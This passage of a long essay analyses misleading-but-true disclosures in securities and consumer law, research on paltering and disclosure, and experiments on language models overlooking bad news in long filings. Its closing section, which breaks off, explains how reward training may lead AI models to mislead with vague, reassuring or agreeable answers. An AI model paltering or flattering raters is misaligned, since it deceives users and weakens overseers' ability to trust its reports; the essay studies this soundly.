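Some judges think that a risk factor concerns only the future. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), which Katten quotes, the Sixth Circuit called risk disclosures "inherently prospective in nature" and held that they are not meant to tell investors what is currently harming the company. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels of that court. The court assumed that people learn nothing about the present from a statement about the future, which is plainly wrong in ordinary speech. For example, a seller who knows that a house's basement is flooded misleads a buyer by saying only that it could flood.

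The Ninth Circuit holds that a warning can mislead once the event has occurred, even if no damage has followed. A third group of judges asks whether the damage had begun or was coming. In *Williams v. Globus Medical* (2017), a company had warned that losing a distributor could reduce its sales when it had already dropped one. The Third Circuit ruled for the company because the investors had not adequately alleged that sales were suffering when it gave the warning. In *Karth v. Keryx* (2021), the First Circuit asked whether the risk was nearly certain to bring financial disaster. Bumatay's position is similar, though he would apparently consider a warning misleading if the company knew that serious harm was coming.

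This third approach keeps investors from suing over every small mishap, but it rewards companies for not thinking about consequences. Alphabet's lawyers assessed the company's bug and wrote a memo about what they expected, which helped the investors' case. Under Bumatay's reasoning, Facebook was better off because nobody had alleged a similar memo. The materiality requirement is a better filter because it excludes trivial events without requiring proof that the company predicted the damage. Misuse of thirty million people's data would probably be material, especially at a company that had settled federal charges over its privacy practices in 2012.

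Two recent decisions favored investors but did not really test this disagreement. In the Second Circuit's *City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System v. Peloton Interactive, Inc.* (2025), the exercise-bike maker had warned that excess inventory might force it to cut prices. The investors alleged that it already had too much inventory and was already discounting it and losing revenue. The court let the claim proceed but did not address the safe harbor. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Judge Jon Newman dissented because he thought other information available to investors kept the statements from misleading them. He was also confident that the investors would fail to prove intent.

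The Ninth Circuit went further in a case about Funko, which makes vinyl figures of film and television characters. In 2019 Funko wrote off $16.8 million of inventory, and its share price fell 40 percent in a day. In four filings during 2022, it warned that it "could have excess inventory" and gave the 2019 loss as an example. Meanwhile, the investors alleged, the racks at its new Arizona warehouse were full by the end of May, workers were soon searching for lost products 120 times a day, and hundreds of shipping containers sat in the parking lot. They also alleged that a supervisor estimated 30 percent of the goods sent there were unsellable.

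Judge Salvador Mendoza (2026), in *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko Inc.*, held that the safe harbor did not cover the inventory warnings because they made a claim about the present, not a forecast. The warnings were misleading because they carried an "implicit assertion about the present that the risk identified has not happened yet." Funko's reference to 2019 also suggested that 2022 was different. Mendoza added that investors can establish that such a warning was false without showing actual knowledge, because what executives knew belongs to the separate question of scienter.

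American Express's warning was merely too vague to give it a defense, but Funko's warning was itself the half-truth. The safe harbor could not protect that warning, no matter how many others the company had printed.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which usually sides with business, questioned whether leaving out a past event can turn a forward-looking statement into a statement of present fact. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of Amicus Curiae* supported Funko's request for a rehearing. The judges refused on September 2, 2026, and added a passage in which they called the case against Funko even clearer than those against Facebook and Alphabet, because the harm had already occurred. For the same reason, a court that requires harm could also have ruled against Funko, and probably against Peloton. The appeals courts differ on situations like Facebook's, in which the event had occurred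 but the damage was still unknown.

### Sentences, conversations and hindsight

Langevoort thinks courts wrongly interpret disclosures "at the level of words and sentences but not dialogue or conversation." He argues that an annual report is partly the start of a conversation, because analysts question managers about it on conference calls and share prices move with the answers. Ordinary conversation depends on cooperation. For example, a local who gives a stranger perfect directions to a restaurant hasn't helped if he doesn't mention that it has closed. Langevoort would presume that companies cooperate with investors in the same way, so that investors may rely on the natural implications of what they read.

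He observes that neither McKeown nor Bumatay analyzed Facebook's warning as a half-truth, although it fits the definition well. He also suspects that by February 2017 the misuse was a known problem that Facebook should have discussed in full elsewhere in the report, not just a risk factor. His criticism applies better to Bumatay, who parsed the grammar of each warning, than to McKeown, who asked what a reader would conclude.

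But investors know that a company's lawyers drafted its risk factors to protect it, so they may not expect the frankness they would from a helpful local. Langevoort concedes that a savvy reader should not assume corporate disclosures are complete, but he argues that people are entitled to rely on what the disclosures naturally imply because the law has long prohibited half-truths. This is a sound argument about who should bear the risk of a misunderstanding, but it does not show that investors misunderstand.

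Companies object that hindsight makes every risk factor look false. They list dozens of dangers, some come true, and lawyers then search for signs that the trouble had already begun. Bumatay insisted that a warning does not become false because the risk later materializes, and does not oblige a company to disclose "every bad thing that ever happened to it." McKeown's rule is consistent with the first point, since it depends on what had happened by the filing date, but courts may apply it loosely. Mendoza treated all four of Funko's filings alike, even though Funko made the first in March 2022 and the events he listed against them began in April.

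The rule might also lead cautious lawyers to prefer vague warnings, although Becker and Easterbrook wanted specific ones. As one court quoted by Katten explained, a warning that "input prices may rise" implies almost nothing about today's prices. If a company warns that the price of its main input may rise above $5, readers will conclude that it is now below $5. Specific warnings tell investors more about the present, so they are easier to prove misleading.

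Companies could also write every warning in both tenses, saying that problems "have occurred and may occur again." Facebook did this for hacking. If every company adopts the phrase, it will become boilerplate too, but a court could still ask whether it conceals one event that matters much more than the rest.

Funko handled another risk better. In May 2022 it warned that delays in a software upgrade could harm its business. In August it disclosed that it had postponed the remaining work until 2023 and warned of "further delays." Mendoza rejected the investors' claim about these warnings. Funko had disclosed the postponement and used the word "further," so readers could tell which part of the risk had already come true.

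## Fine print and rules on the form of disclosures

In consumer law, the test for a misleading statement starts with what the audience ended up believing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a statute that bans "deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) reduced decades of decisions to three elements. There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, the consumers it is likely to mislead must be acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the seller meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was actually misled.

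The FTC decides whether an advertisement is likely to mislead by looking at its net impression, the belief that the whole advertisement leaves in its audience. That belief can be false even if every sentence is true. The FTC promised to examine "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately," a phrase it borrowed from an appeals court.

### Why fine print may not cure a headline

Judge Meskill ruled for Detroit Edison partly because a "diligent investor" could have followed its note on non-cash income. The FTC expects much less effort from consumers. It wrote that reasonable people often do not read a whole advertisement, so accurate text may not correct a false headline.

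Fine print is still acceptable for minor qualifications. Litton Industries, which sold microwave ovens, advertised the results of surveys of independent service technicians and disclosed in fine print that the surveys covered only agencies Litton had authorized. The FTC found this inadequate because the headline misled readers about whom Litton had surveyed. But it accepted fine print for the words "Litton and one other brand," which it considered a qualification of limited relevance. In a contest case, the FTC decided that the text cured a possibly misleading headline, since nobody could enter without reading it.

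The FTC is also skeptical of hedging. Listerine's makers stated that their mouthwash could not absolutely prevent colds, then promised that users would have fewer of them. The FTC held that this "pro forma" disclaimer did not correct the false message that Listerine prevents colds. Judge Becker had reasoned that the Taj Mahal warnings were so strong that no sensible investor would rely on the partnership's optimism. Under the FTC's approach, he would have had to ask what investors still believed about the casino after reading both the warnings and the optimistic statements.

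Sellers are not responsible for every misunderstanding. The FTC's example is a customer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a seller is liable if an advertisement misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, or if it has two reasonable meanings and one is false. Judge Kaufman, dissenting in Detroit Edison, wanted to treat the company in much the same way.

The FTC's approach differs from securities law, where judges usually imagine a single reasonable investor. Suppose a quarter of the people who read the pump maker's annual report conclude that business will continue as before. A judge could decide that a reasonable investor would have understood the report as the other three-quarters did. If the report were an advertisement, the FTC could call it deceptive because a quarter of its readers misunderstood it.

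### The $3.50 check

The Ninth Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Cyberspace.com LLC* (2006) shows how badly a true disclosure can fail. Between January 1999 and mid-2000, four companies controlled by Ian Eisenberg and Chris Hebard mailed about 4.4 million offers of internet access to households and small businesses. Each contained a check, usually for $3.50, printed with the recipient's name and phone number. The check was attached to a form that looked like an invoice, with columns for an account number and a "discount taken." Small print on the back stated that anyone who cashed the check agreed to pay a monthly fee for internet service. Nothing on the front of the check or the invoice mentioned this.

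At least 225,000 recipients cashed or deposited the check. The companies then added $19.95 or $29.95 a month to these customers' ordinary phone bills. Less than 1 percent of the customers ever logged on, and Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain inferred that most of the others did not know they had bought anything.

Some customers may have known they were signing up and never got around to using the service, but it is hard to believe that many people would knowingly agree to pay $20 a month to get $3.50. The companies had also received complaints. When they tried to sell one of the businesses in 1999, they told prospective buyers that a number of customers were signing up without realizing it.

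Only about 5 percent of the people who received the mailing cashed the check, so the figures don't show that it fooled most of them. The rest may have read the back, suspected a trick or thrown the envelope away. O'Scannlain focused on the nearly 225,000 people who had acted on the offer, and he rejected the argument that all of them had behaved unreasonably.

In June 2000, after the mailings had stopped, Cyberspace.com commissioned a survey. Of 256 people who read the fine print on the back of the check, 87.9 percent understood that cashing it meant buying internet service, and about 31 people did not. The companies' lawyer conceded that this proved only that most people can understand the fine print when someone draws their attention to it. The survey did not test whether anyone would notice it unprompted.

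The Ninth Circuit held that the mailing was deceptive as a matter of law, so the FTC did not need to prove it at trial. The trial judge had set consumer redress at $17,676,897, or about $79 for each customer. A toll-free number for refunds did not help the companies. Eisenberg was personally liable because he had reviewed some of the checks and had heard from a billing manager about customers who didn't know they had signed up.

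The Ninth Circuit relied on its Cyberspace.com decision in *FTC v. AMG Capital Management, LLC* (2018), where it ruled without a trial that a payday lender's loan note was deceptive and upheld an order to pay $1.27 billion. Judge Carlos Bea thought that whoever decides the facts at trial should determine whether a document like this was likely to deceive. His caution makes sense for a closer case than the check in Cyberspace.com, since a judge who rules without a trial is guessing how other readers would understand the document. In 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the award because the provision the FTC had used in both cases does not authorize courts to order payments. The FTC can still seek redress for consumers, but by slower routes.

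### Measuring what people understood

The FTC often requires sellers to make a disclosure "clear and conspicuous." Its endorsement guides, revised in 2023, define this as "difficult to miss" and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. If an advertiser makes a claim visually, the disclosure should be visual too. Online, it should be unavoidable. Nothing else in the advertisement should contradict or weaken it. Eisenberg's fine print was fairly easy to understand but very easy to miss, and his survey tested only whether people understood it.

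The FTC accepts copy tests as evidence of what an advertisement conveys. In a typical test, researchers recruit people from the intended audience, show them the advertisement roughly as they would normally encounter it, and ask what message they took from it. The researchers start with open questions and ask about the disputed claim only afterward, because a pointed question can suggest an answer. A control group sees a version without the disputed feature, so the researchers can subtract the mistakes people would have made anyway.

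For the $3.50 check, the control version could have had the monthly fee printed on the front. Suppose that 60 percent of the people who saw the real mailing thought the check was a refund, and 15 percent of the people who saw the control version thought so:

60 − 15 = 45 percentage points

The mailing's design would then account for the false belief in about 45 of every 100 people, while the other 15 who held it might have misread almost any mailing.

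Copy tests may understate how many people would miss the fine print, because people who know they are in a study probably read more carefully than people opening their mail. Small changes in the questions can also change the results, which gives each side a reason to hire its own researcher. The FTC doesn't need a test when it can tell what an advertisement implies by looking at it, but otherwise it needs outside evidence. It once dismissed a complaint that unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska misled buyers into thinking Alaska Natives had made them by hand, because nobody had shown that buyers believed this.

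Judges in the securities cases had no evidence comparable to a copy test. In Detroit Edison's case, such a test could have shown whether ordinary shareholders mistook the non-cash income for cash.

### Plain English and the 15-page rule

The SEC also tries to prevent confusing disclosures by regulating their form in advance. Since 1998, its plain-English rule has required companies to write the cover pages, summary and risk factors of a prospectus in short sentences and everyday words, using the active voice and avoiding legal jargon and multiple negatives. A companion provision covers the whole prospectus and warns companies against vague boilerplate. An SEC reviewer can check most of these requirements by reading the page. But the pump maker's investors would still miss a plainly worded sentence such as "our largest customer will stop buying in March" if it appeared on page 214.

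Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure rules, requires companies to discuss the material risks of investing in them, organize the discussion under headings and explain how each risk affects the company. In 2020 the SEC added two requirements to make long risk factors sections easier to use. A company whose section exceeds 15 pages must summarize the main risks near the front of the document, in a bulleted or numbered list of no more than two pages. Companies must also put any risks that could apply to any company at the end of the section, under the heading "General Risk Factors," though the SEC discourages including such risks.

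The summary requirement has not made risk factor sections shorter. The average section at S&P 500 companies grew from just over 12 pages in 2020 to nearly 14 in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026). In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, SEC chair Paul Atkins recalled that when he supported the 2005 rule that brought risk factors into annual reports, he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on what worried managers most. He said that after the 2020 change, some companies may have cut their sections to under 15 pages, but many more kept the length and added a summary at the top.

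Both averages are below 15 pages, so the threshold gives many of these companies no reason to cut. Some of the growth may also reflect new dangers, as the US Impact Investing Alliance told the SEC. But companies have a strong reason to keep their lists long. The lawyer Eric Juergens compared risk factors to "a free insurance policy," since investors cannot easily complain that a company hid a risk it had listed. A company that deletes a warning loses some of that protection, while one that keeps a long list only has to add a two-page summary.

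The summary may still help, because someone who would never read 40 pages of risks might read two pages. But the company chooses which risks to call the main ones, so a careless or dishonest choice could make the full list less likely to inform anyone.

The separate heading is a good idea in principle because it shows readers which warnings they can skip. But as Baxter's case showed, a company can easily add its name or product to a general warning. If it changes "storms could disrupt our business" to "storms could disrupt deliveries of our pumps", it arguably no longer has to put the warning under the heading, even though readers learn almost nothing more.

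### M&T Bank and the meaning of "specific"

Length and placement can be measured, but deciding whether a warning is specific enough takes judgment. The Third Circuit considered that question in *Jaroslawicz v. M&T Bank* (2020). M&T had agreed in 2012 to buy Hudson City, another bank, and needed regulators' approval. The two banks warned shareholders in their proxy statement that regulators might delay the merger, which did not close until 2015. Hudson City shareholders sued, alleging that the banks had left out reasons to expect trouble with regulators. They alleged that M&T had moved customers from free checking accounts into accounts with fees and that its controls against money laundering were deficient.

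The trial judge dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived the claims about omitted risks. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Clarifies Requirements Applicable to Risk Factor Disclosures in Merger Proxies* summarizes the court's holding that risk disclosures under Item 105 must be specific, in plain English and related to the company's own business, so generic discussion is not enough. Every bank that wants to merge needs regulatory approval and might have to wait for it, but shareholders deciding whether to accept M&T's offer needed to know what regulators might object to at M&T.

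The court rejected the claims about the banks' statements of opinion and repeated that securities law does not require total disclosure or allow companies to be judged in hindsight. It decided the case in June 2020, two months before the SEC adopted the new heading for general risks. The heading would not have helped the shareholders, because moving the banks' warning to the end of the section would not have added the missing facts about M&T.

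The decision may also be less secure since the Supreme Court's ruling on pure omissions in *Macquarie*. That ruling concerned Rule 10b-5(b), but the rule on proxy statements has similar wording, so companies can now argue that shareholders must identify a statement that misled them, not just a breach of Item 105. The M&T shareholders could point to the general warning about delay, much as Facebook's shareholders pointed to its warnings about misuse of data.

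### What the SEC may change

Atkins wants shorter risk sections and has suggested two ways to get them. The SEC, or each company, could publish a separate list of risks common to most businesses, such as natural disasters and new legislation, and companies could refer to it as they would to a contract's general terms and conditions. Or the SEC could promise companies that leaving out the effects of well-known events likely to affect most businesses will not count as a material omission.

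Investors learn nothing about a particular company from a warning that every company prints, so moving it elsewhere loses very little. But a common risk can affect companies very differently. If the pump maker's only factory stands on a flood plain, a shared entry about natural disasters would hide this important fact. Bloomberg Government reports that Norges Bank Investment Management made a similar objection to a safe harbor for shared risks, because investors want to know how each company is exposed and what it plans to do. The pension fund CalPERS agreed with companies that boilerplate is useless but opposed replacing company-specific disclosures with a shared list.

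Like Justice Marshall in *TSC*, Atkins would give companies less reason to write so much by making it safer to leave things out. This second idea of his would not stop a company that wants to overwhelm its readers with information. Nasdaq would go further and have the SEC state in its rules that risk factors concern only the future. That might have protected Funko's warnings about inventory.

The SEC has meanwhile proposed removing the requirement for most companies. Under its *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (May 2026), 80.8 percent of public companies would fall into a category with lighter duties. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* explains that these companies would no longer have to include risk factors in their annual and quarterly reports, though the largest companies still would. Those largest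 companies account for 93.5 percent of the market value of publicly held shares, so most invested money would remain covered. But few analysts follow the smallest companies, and their investors have fewer other places to learn about the risks.

Many of the exempt companies would probably keep printing warnings, because forecasts without them lose one of the safe harbor's defenses. The plan was still a proposal at the end of October 2026.

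A broader proposal on "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices" was on the SEC's agenda for October, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026). *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*, from the law firm Hunton, suggested that it might cover risk factors. The SEC's November proposal on executives' pay, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), does not list Item 105, the risk-factor rule, among the rules it would amend.

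### Judging the impression or fixing the form

The net-impression test works best against tricks that nobody predicted. A regulator writing rules for internet advertising in 1998 would hardly have thought to ban checks attached to imitation invoices. The FTC didn't need such a rule, because it could look at the whole mailing and ask what people would take it for. A fixed requirement to disclose the monthly fee in plain words might even have helped Eisenberg, because he could have complied by printing the fee on the back of the check.

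The FTC usually acts after people have lost money. In the Cyberspace.com case, the last mailing went out in March 2000, and the appeals court ruled in July 2006. Honest sellers also face uncertainty, because they cannot predict how a judge will think customers read their disclosures. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, though many states have similar laws that let them sue.

Sellers who lose can also start again with a different product. Courthouse News reports that the online marketer EDebitPay paid $2.2 million in 2008 to settle FTC charges over prepaid cards and short-term loans. A day before its owners signed the order, they were offering a "Century Platinum" card that looked like a credit card with a $10,000 limit but was a membership in an online shopping club. The FTC had to go back to court to have them held in contempt.

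Rules about form are much easier to follow and enforce. Anyone can count 15 pages or look for a heading, and a company knows before it publishes whether it has complied. These rules also help investors compare documents, since investors know where each company must put its risks. And they can prevent problems that no one would sue over, such as a page of needless jargon.

Rules on length are easy to game. The SEC requires a summary when a company's risk section runs past 15 pages, so a company can stop at 14 and a half, or keep all 40 and add the summary. Greif, a packaging manufacturer, told the SEC that companies should concentrate on the risks unique to them. Other commenters on the companies' side suggested new guidance or a page limit to achieve this. A page limit would force managers to choose which risks to include, but it could also give them an excuse to leave out an awkward one.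 It would do little to stop companies from scattering information across different places. MassPRIM, a pension manager, complained to the SEC about this when companies suggested letting notices on their websites count as disclosure.

Combining the two approaches avoids some of these problems, as long as following the rules on form does not excuse a package or message that is misleading as a whole. Gerber sold "Fruit Juice Snacks" for toddlers in packages with pictures of fruit, although the two main ingredients were corn syrup and sugar and the only juice was white grape, according to Truth in Advertising's *Truth is Not Always a Defense*. Gerber had printed the ingredient list that federal rules required. When parents sued under California law, the trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in 2008. The appeals judges thought shoppers should be able to expect the ingredient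 list to confirm what they had seen on the front of the box, and should not have to turn the box around to find out whether the front was misleading.

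## What readers miss in long reports and disclosed conflicts

Judges in the securities cases mostly had to guess how investors read. Meskill thought a diligent investor would follow Detroit Edison's note, and Easterbrook assumed professionals had already found Baxter's warnings and adjusted its share price. Researchers have since tested assumptions like these in experiments and against decades of share prices.

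### Changes that investors overlook

Companies usually write an annual report by editing the previous year's. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, used this habit to test whether investors notice when the wording changes. They took the quarterly and annual reports that American companies filed between 1995 and 2014 and compared each with the company's report from a year earlier, using several standard measures of similarity. Then they calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the companies that had changed their wording least and betting against those that had changed it most.

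The most profitable version of this strategy earned 1.88 percent a month more than standard models of risk would predict:

1.88 × 12 = about 22.6 percent a year, without compounding

That version used only changes in the risk factors section. Strategies based on whole documents earned much less, roughly a third to half of a percent a month. The changes also predicted companies' later profits, news announcements and bankruptcies, so the new wording contained real information. But share prices barely reacted when the reports came out.

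One of the examples is Baxter, the company in Easterbrook's case. In its February 2010 annual report, Baxter added a good deal about its infusion pumps and their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, but investors hardly responded. The share price fell sharply that spring, as newspapers reported tougher regulation and then a recall of the pumps, though Baxter had also cut its profit forecast in April.

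These results count against the idea that the price of a widely followed stock already reflects whatever a company has published. A few investors may have noticed the changes without trading enough to move the price, so the results don't prove that nobody read the reports. The profits are also calculated before trading costs and depend on the risk models being right. Even so, it is hard to explain why public information would take months to affect prices if investors had understood it at once.

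The strategy works only if companies change their wording when their situation changes, which American Express did not do.

Paul Atkins, the SEC chair, blames some of investors' trouble on the volume of disclosure. After his December 2025 remarks on "disclosure overload", Sandy Peters, who works on financial reporting policy at the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, pointed out that the institute had challenged this idea in 2013. *Lazy Prices* partly supports both views. Changes would be easier to spot in a shorter report, but the most valuable ones were in the risk factors, which Atkins wants companies to cut.

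### Disclosed conflicts of interest

Even people who notice a disclosure may not know what to do with it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked some of their roughly 150 student participants to estimate how much money was in each jar after seeing it briefly from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, gave them advice. The researchers paid the estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for accuracy and others more if their estimator guessed high. They told only some of the estimators about this conflict of interest.

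Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $20 when the conflict was hidden and about $24 when the estimators knew about it. Estimators who knew were more skeptical, guessing about $6 below the advice instead of about $3. But the advice had risen by $4, so their estimates still went up, from about $17 to about $18.

Cain and his colleagues gave two explanations for the more biased advice. Advisers who expect listeners to discount what they hear can exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel entitled to exaggerate because the listeners have had fair warning. The estimators knew which way the advice was biased but not by how much, and they found it difficult to ignore a number once they had heard it.

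In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers reported further experiments in which advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict. People also judged biased advice less harshly when the adviser had disclosed the conflict. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Cain, Loewenstein and Sunita Sah found that listeners trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing might look like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure eased if someone else made the disclosure or if listeners could decide in private.

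None of this justifies keeping conflicts secret. The advisers in the coin experiment could not refuse the payment that biased them, and they had no reputation to protect. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. A bank such as Morgan Stanley has repeat business to protect, and shareholders can read about its fee without facing the bankers. But in *Vento*, Bouchard ordered disclosure only of how much the bank would earn, so shareholders still had to guess how far the money had influenced its opinion that the deal was fair.

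Making warnings more specific, as Becker and Easterbrook wanted, doesn't reliably make investors more cautious either. Yoo and Tan (2025), in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures*, found that more detail about the consequences of a risk made people less willing to invest, while more detail about its causes could make them more willing. A company that explains exactly how its steel supply might fail may sound as though it has the problem under control.

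### How people palter and how listeners react

Disclosing a conflict at least gives listeners a reason to be suspicious, which someone who palters, or misleads with true statements, tries to avoid. In *Artful Paltering* (2016), Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues surveyed 184 managers on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. Fifty-two percent admitted paltering in some or most of their negotiations, while only 21 percent admitted telling outright lies that often. About a third thought they were being honest when they paltered, but only 5 percent thought so about their lies.

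The survey's data warrant some caution because one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in four other papers (Gordon, 2023, *Harvard Business School is withdrawing papers from its dishonesty expert*). Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. The Harvard Crimson (2023) reported that she maintained her innocence, and that six researchers had asked 143 of her co-authors to say who had collected the data for their joint papers. According to the resulting page on the paltering paper, Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors said the survey of managers was the only study for which she was involved in collecting data. The fourth did not know. Rogers has posted the survey data online, where others can examine them.

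The experiments therefore deserve more weight than the 52 percent. In one of them, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. All participants could tell the truth. Half could instead lie ("This car has never had problems"), and the other half could palter by saying how well the car had started in freezing weather the week before. The lie had an 80 percent chance of earning them a dollar, the palter 60 percent and the truth 30 percent. Although the palter was less likely to earn the dollar than the lie, 71 percent of those who could palter did so, compared with 55 percent of those who could lie.

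In another experiment, 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land, face to face, to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for shops and offices than for housing. The buyer always planned commercial development, and the researchers prompted the students to ask him whether he did. Some buyers admitted it, some lied, and some paltered by replying, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

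| The buyer's answer | Sellers who then expected commercial development | Lowest price sellers would accept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The palter worked almost as well as the lie, even though the sellers had asked the right question and the buyer had not answered it. This weakens the argument that investors can protect themselves by questioning managers on conference calls. Analysts have more experience than these students, but they too have to notice when a true and relevant-sounding reply doesn't answer the question.

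After the sellers learned what the buyer had really planned, they rated his honesty on a seven-point scale. Truthful buyers scored 6.0, palterers 3.0 and liars 2.3. The difference between palterers and liars could have been due to chance, but with fewer than thirty sellers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Sellers also became much less willing to deal again with buyers who had paltered or lied. In a later online experiment with 155 people, participants judged an exposed palterer's behavior about as unethical as a liar's.

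People who mislead with true statements (paltering) tend to underestimate how angry their listeners will be. Langevoort expects something similar inside companies, where managers and lawyers who often decide what to leave out become skilled at rationalizing it. In his example, a chief executive knows that the largest customers have sharply cut their purchases but gives a presentation entirely about a promising new product and careful cash management.

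Rogers and colleagues also found that people judged a palter more harshly when it answered a direct question than when the speaker volunteered it. Direct questions have long mattered in American law too. In *Laidlaw v. Organ*, an early Supreme Court case that Langevoort discusses, a merchant named Organ bought tobacco after learning privately that the War of 1812 was over, which would raise tobacco prices. The Court held that he had no general duty to share the news. But the seller had asked him whether he had any news, and the Court sent the case back to determine whether Organ had "imposed" on him.

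### Reading filings with a language model

An investor can now put questions to the filing itself by giving it to a language model. An early attempt to measure what this might achieve has not held up. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, had ChatGPT summarize corporate disclosures without a word limit. They treated the share of the text that disappeared as "bloat":

Bloat = 1 − (length of summary ÷ length of original)

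If the pump maker's 300-page report shrank to 60 pages, its bloat would be 0.8. The three researchers withdrew their paper in October 2025 because one of them had tried and failed to reproduce its key results, so its findings are not reliable evidence. They had reported that the summaries explained share price reactions better than the originals did, and that companies with more bloated disclosures had less efficient share prices and larger gaps between what different investors knew.

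The measure also counted everything the model left out as bloat, a weakness that a successful replication would not have fixed. If ChatGPT had dropped the sentence on page 214 about the departing customer, the measure would have counted the most important fact in the pump maker's report as bloat.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tested whether a model that can find a fact in a long filing also takes it into account. They condensed the annual reports of twelve American companies and inserted one realistic piece of bad news into each, such as a costly legal settlement or a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They then asked a model for an investment recommendation, and repeated the request with five neutral paragraphs in place of the bad news:

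Influence = judgment with the bad news − average judgment with neutral text

Next they lengthened the documents from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They added only accounting and legal text unrelated to the company, so a sensible reader would have no reason to change the recommendation.

In the shortest documents, the bad news raised the main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. At 32,000 tokens and above, it had no more effect than an irrelevant paragraph. But when Liu and Liu asked the same model directly about the bad news, it answered correctly for all twelve companies at every length.

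The same pattern appeared in twenty real filings when researchers removed a disclosure that the company itself had written. Removing it from a short excerpt changed a more capable model's judgment by about 4 percentage points, although the estimate was imprecise. Removing it from the complete filing produced no change, even though the model could report the disclosed fact in all twenty cases.

The main model was small, with 9 billion parameters. A version three times as large responded much more strongly and still moved by 3.4 points in the longest documents. A commercial model kept about half of its original response, but at that length the researchers could not distinguish the effect from noise. They did not test the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may do better.

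Moving the bad news closer to the final question made no measurable difference to the small model, but adding more text around it did. The commercial model responded less to the bad news when the surrounding text was other companies' risk disclosures than when it was unrelated, and at 8,000 tokens the bad news among those disclosures even lowered the model's estimate of the chance of default. A company might therefore mislead an AI reader more effectively by flooding its report with similar-sounding risks than by hiding a sentence in an odd place.

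Giving the small model more time to reason did not help. Dividing the filing into chunks and summarizing each one made things worse, because the summaries left out the bad news. Extracting the key facts about the named risk and restating them in a structured form just before asking for the recommendation did help. This raised the influence of the bad news in the longest documents to 8.5 points, but it requires someone to know which risk to extract.

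### Is a fact still buried if an AI assistant can find it?

Companies can reasonably argue that a fact is no longer buried if an AI assistant can find it. In *TSC*, the appeals court imagined a shareholder who would turn four pages and do a calculation. An assistant can do that across hundreds of pages in seconds, and it can also compare this year's wording with last year's, which investors in *Lazy Prices* apparently failed to do. Liu and Liu cite research showing that many retail investors already ask AI tools about companies. If a reasonable investor now reads with an assistant, judges could expect that investor to find more. And if enough traders use these tools, share prices will reflect obscure disclosures sooner, as Easterbrook assumed they did.

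But the models in these experiments found the bad news because they were asked about it specifically. An investor who asks whether any major customer is leaving the pump maker will probably learn of the sentence on page 214, but one who asks only whether to buy the shares may get a recommendation that doesn't take it into account. Similarly, shareholders who didn't ask about Goldman Sachs's stake in Columbia's buyer might not have learned of it.

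The investor may not realize that anything is wrong, because an assistant that can quote the sentence about the customer when asked seems to have taken it into account. Liu and Liu also cite an experiment in which talking to an AI assistant raised investors' confidence in their information more than it improved their judgment.

Nor can an assistant find what a company has not disclosed, such as Morgan Stanley's financing fee in *Vento*.

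For now, the stronger argument is that such facts are buried. The company already knows which fact matters and can state it prominently with little effort, while each investor would have to think of the right question and could get a worse answer from a cheaper model. The companies' argument is better for questions that almost any investor would ask, such as how much debt a company has.

Judges could rely on experiments rather than intuition. Researchers could give common assistants a filing with and without the disputed sentence, ask an ordinary question such as whether to buy the shares, and compare the answers. The FTC's copy tests use a control group in the same way. A company could fairly object that a poor result might come from the model rather than the filing, since Liu and Liu produced the effect with harmless filler and no attempt to hide anything. Better drafting might not fix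 the problem either. Repeating the bad news four times restored less than a third of its original influence in the longest documents, so a sentence in the opening letter that would have warned the pump maker's human readers might not have changed an assistant's recommendation.

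## AI systems that mislead with true statements and vague claims

AI models write reports as well as read them, and a common training method may teach them to mislead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers usually train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to give answers with higher predicted ratings.

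Raters often judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A shopper knows at once whether an assistant was pleasant but may take weeks to discover that the recommended vacuum cleaner has the wrong filter. Long answers look thorough, and few raters have time to check every sentence. Reassurance is more welcome than bad news, and *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) makes the related argument that reward signals favor uncritical agreement. Vague wording is safer than a definite claim, because raters can mark down a claim that proves wrong but can't catch a mistake in "this may help in some cases."

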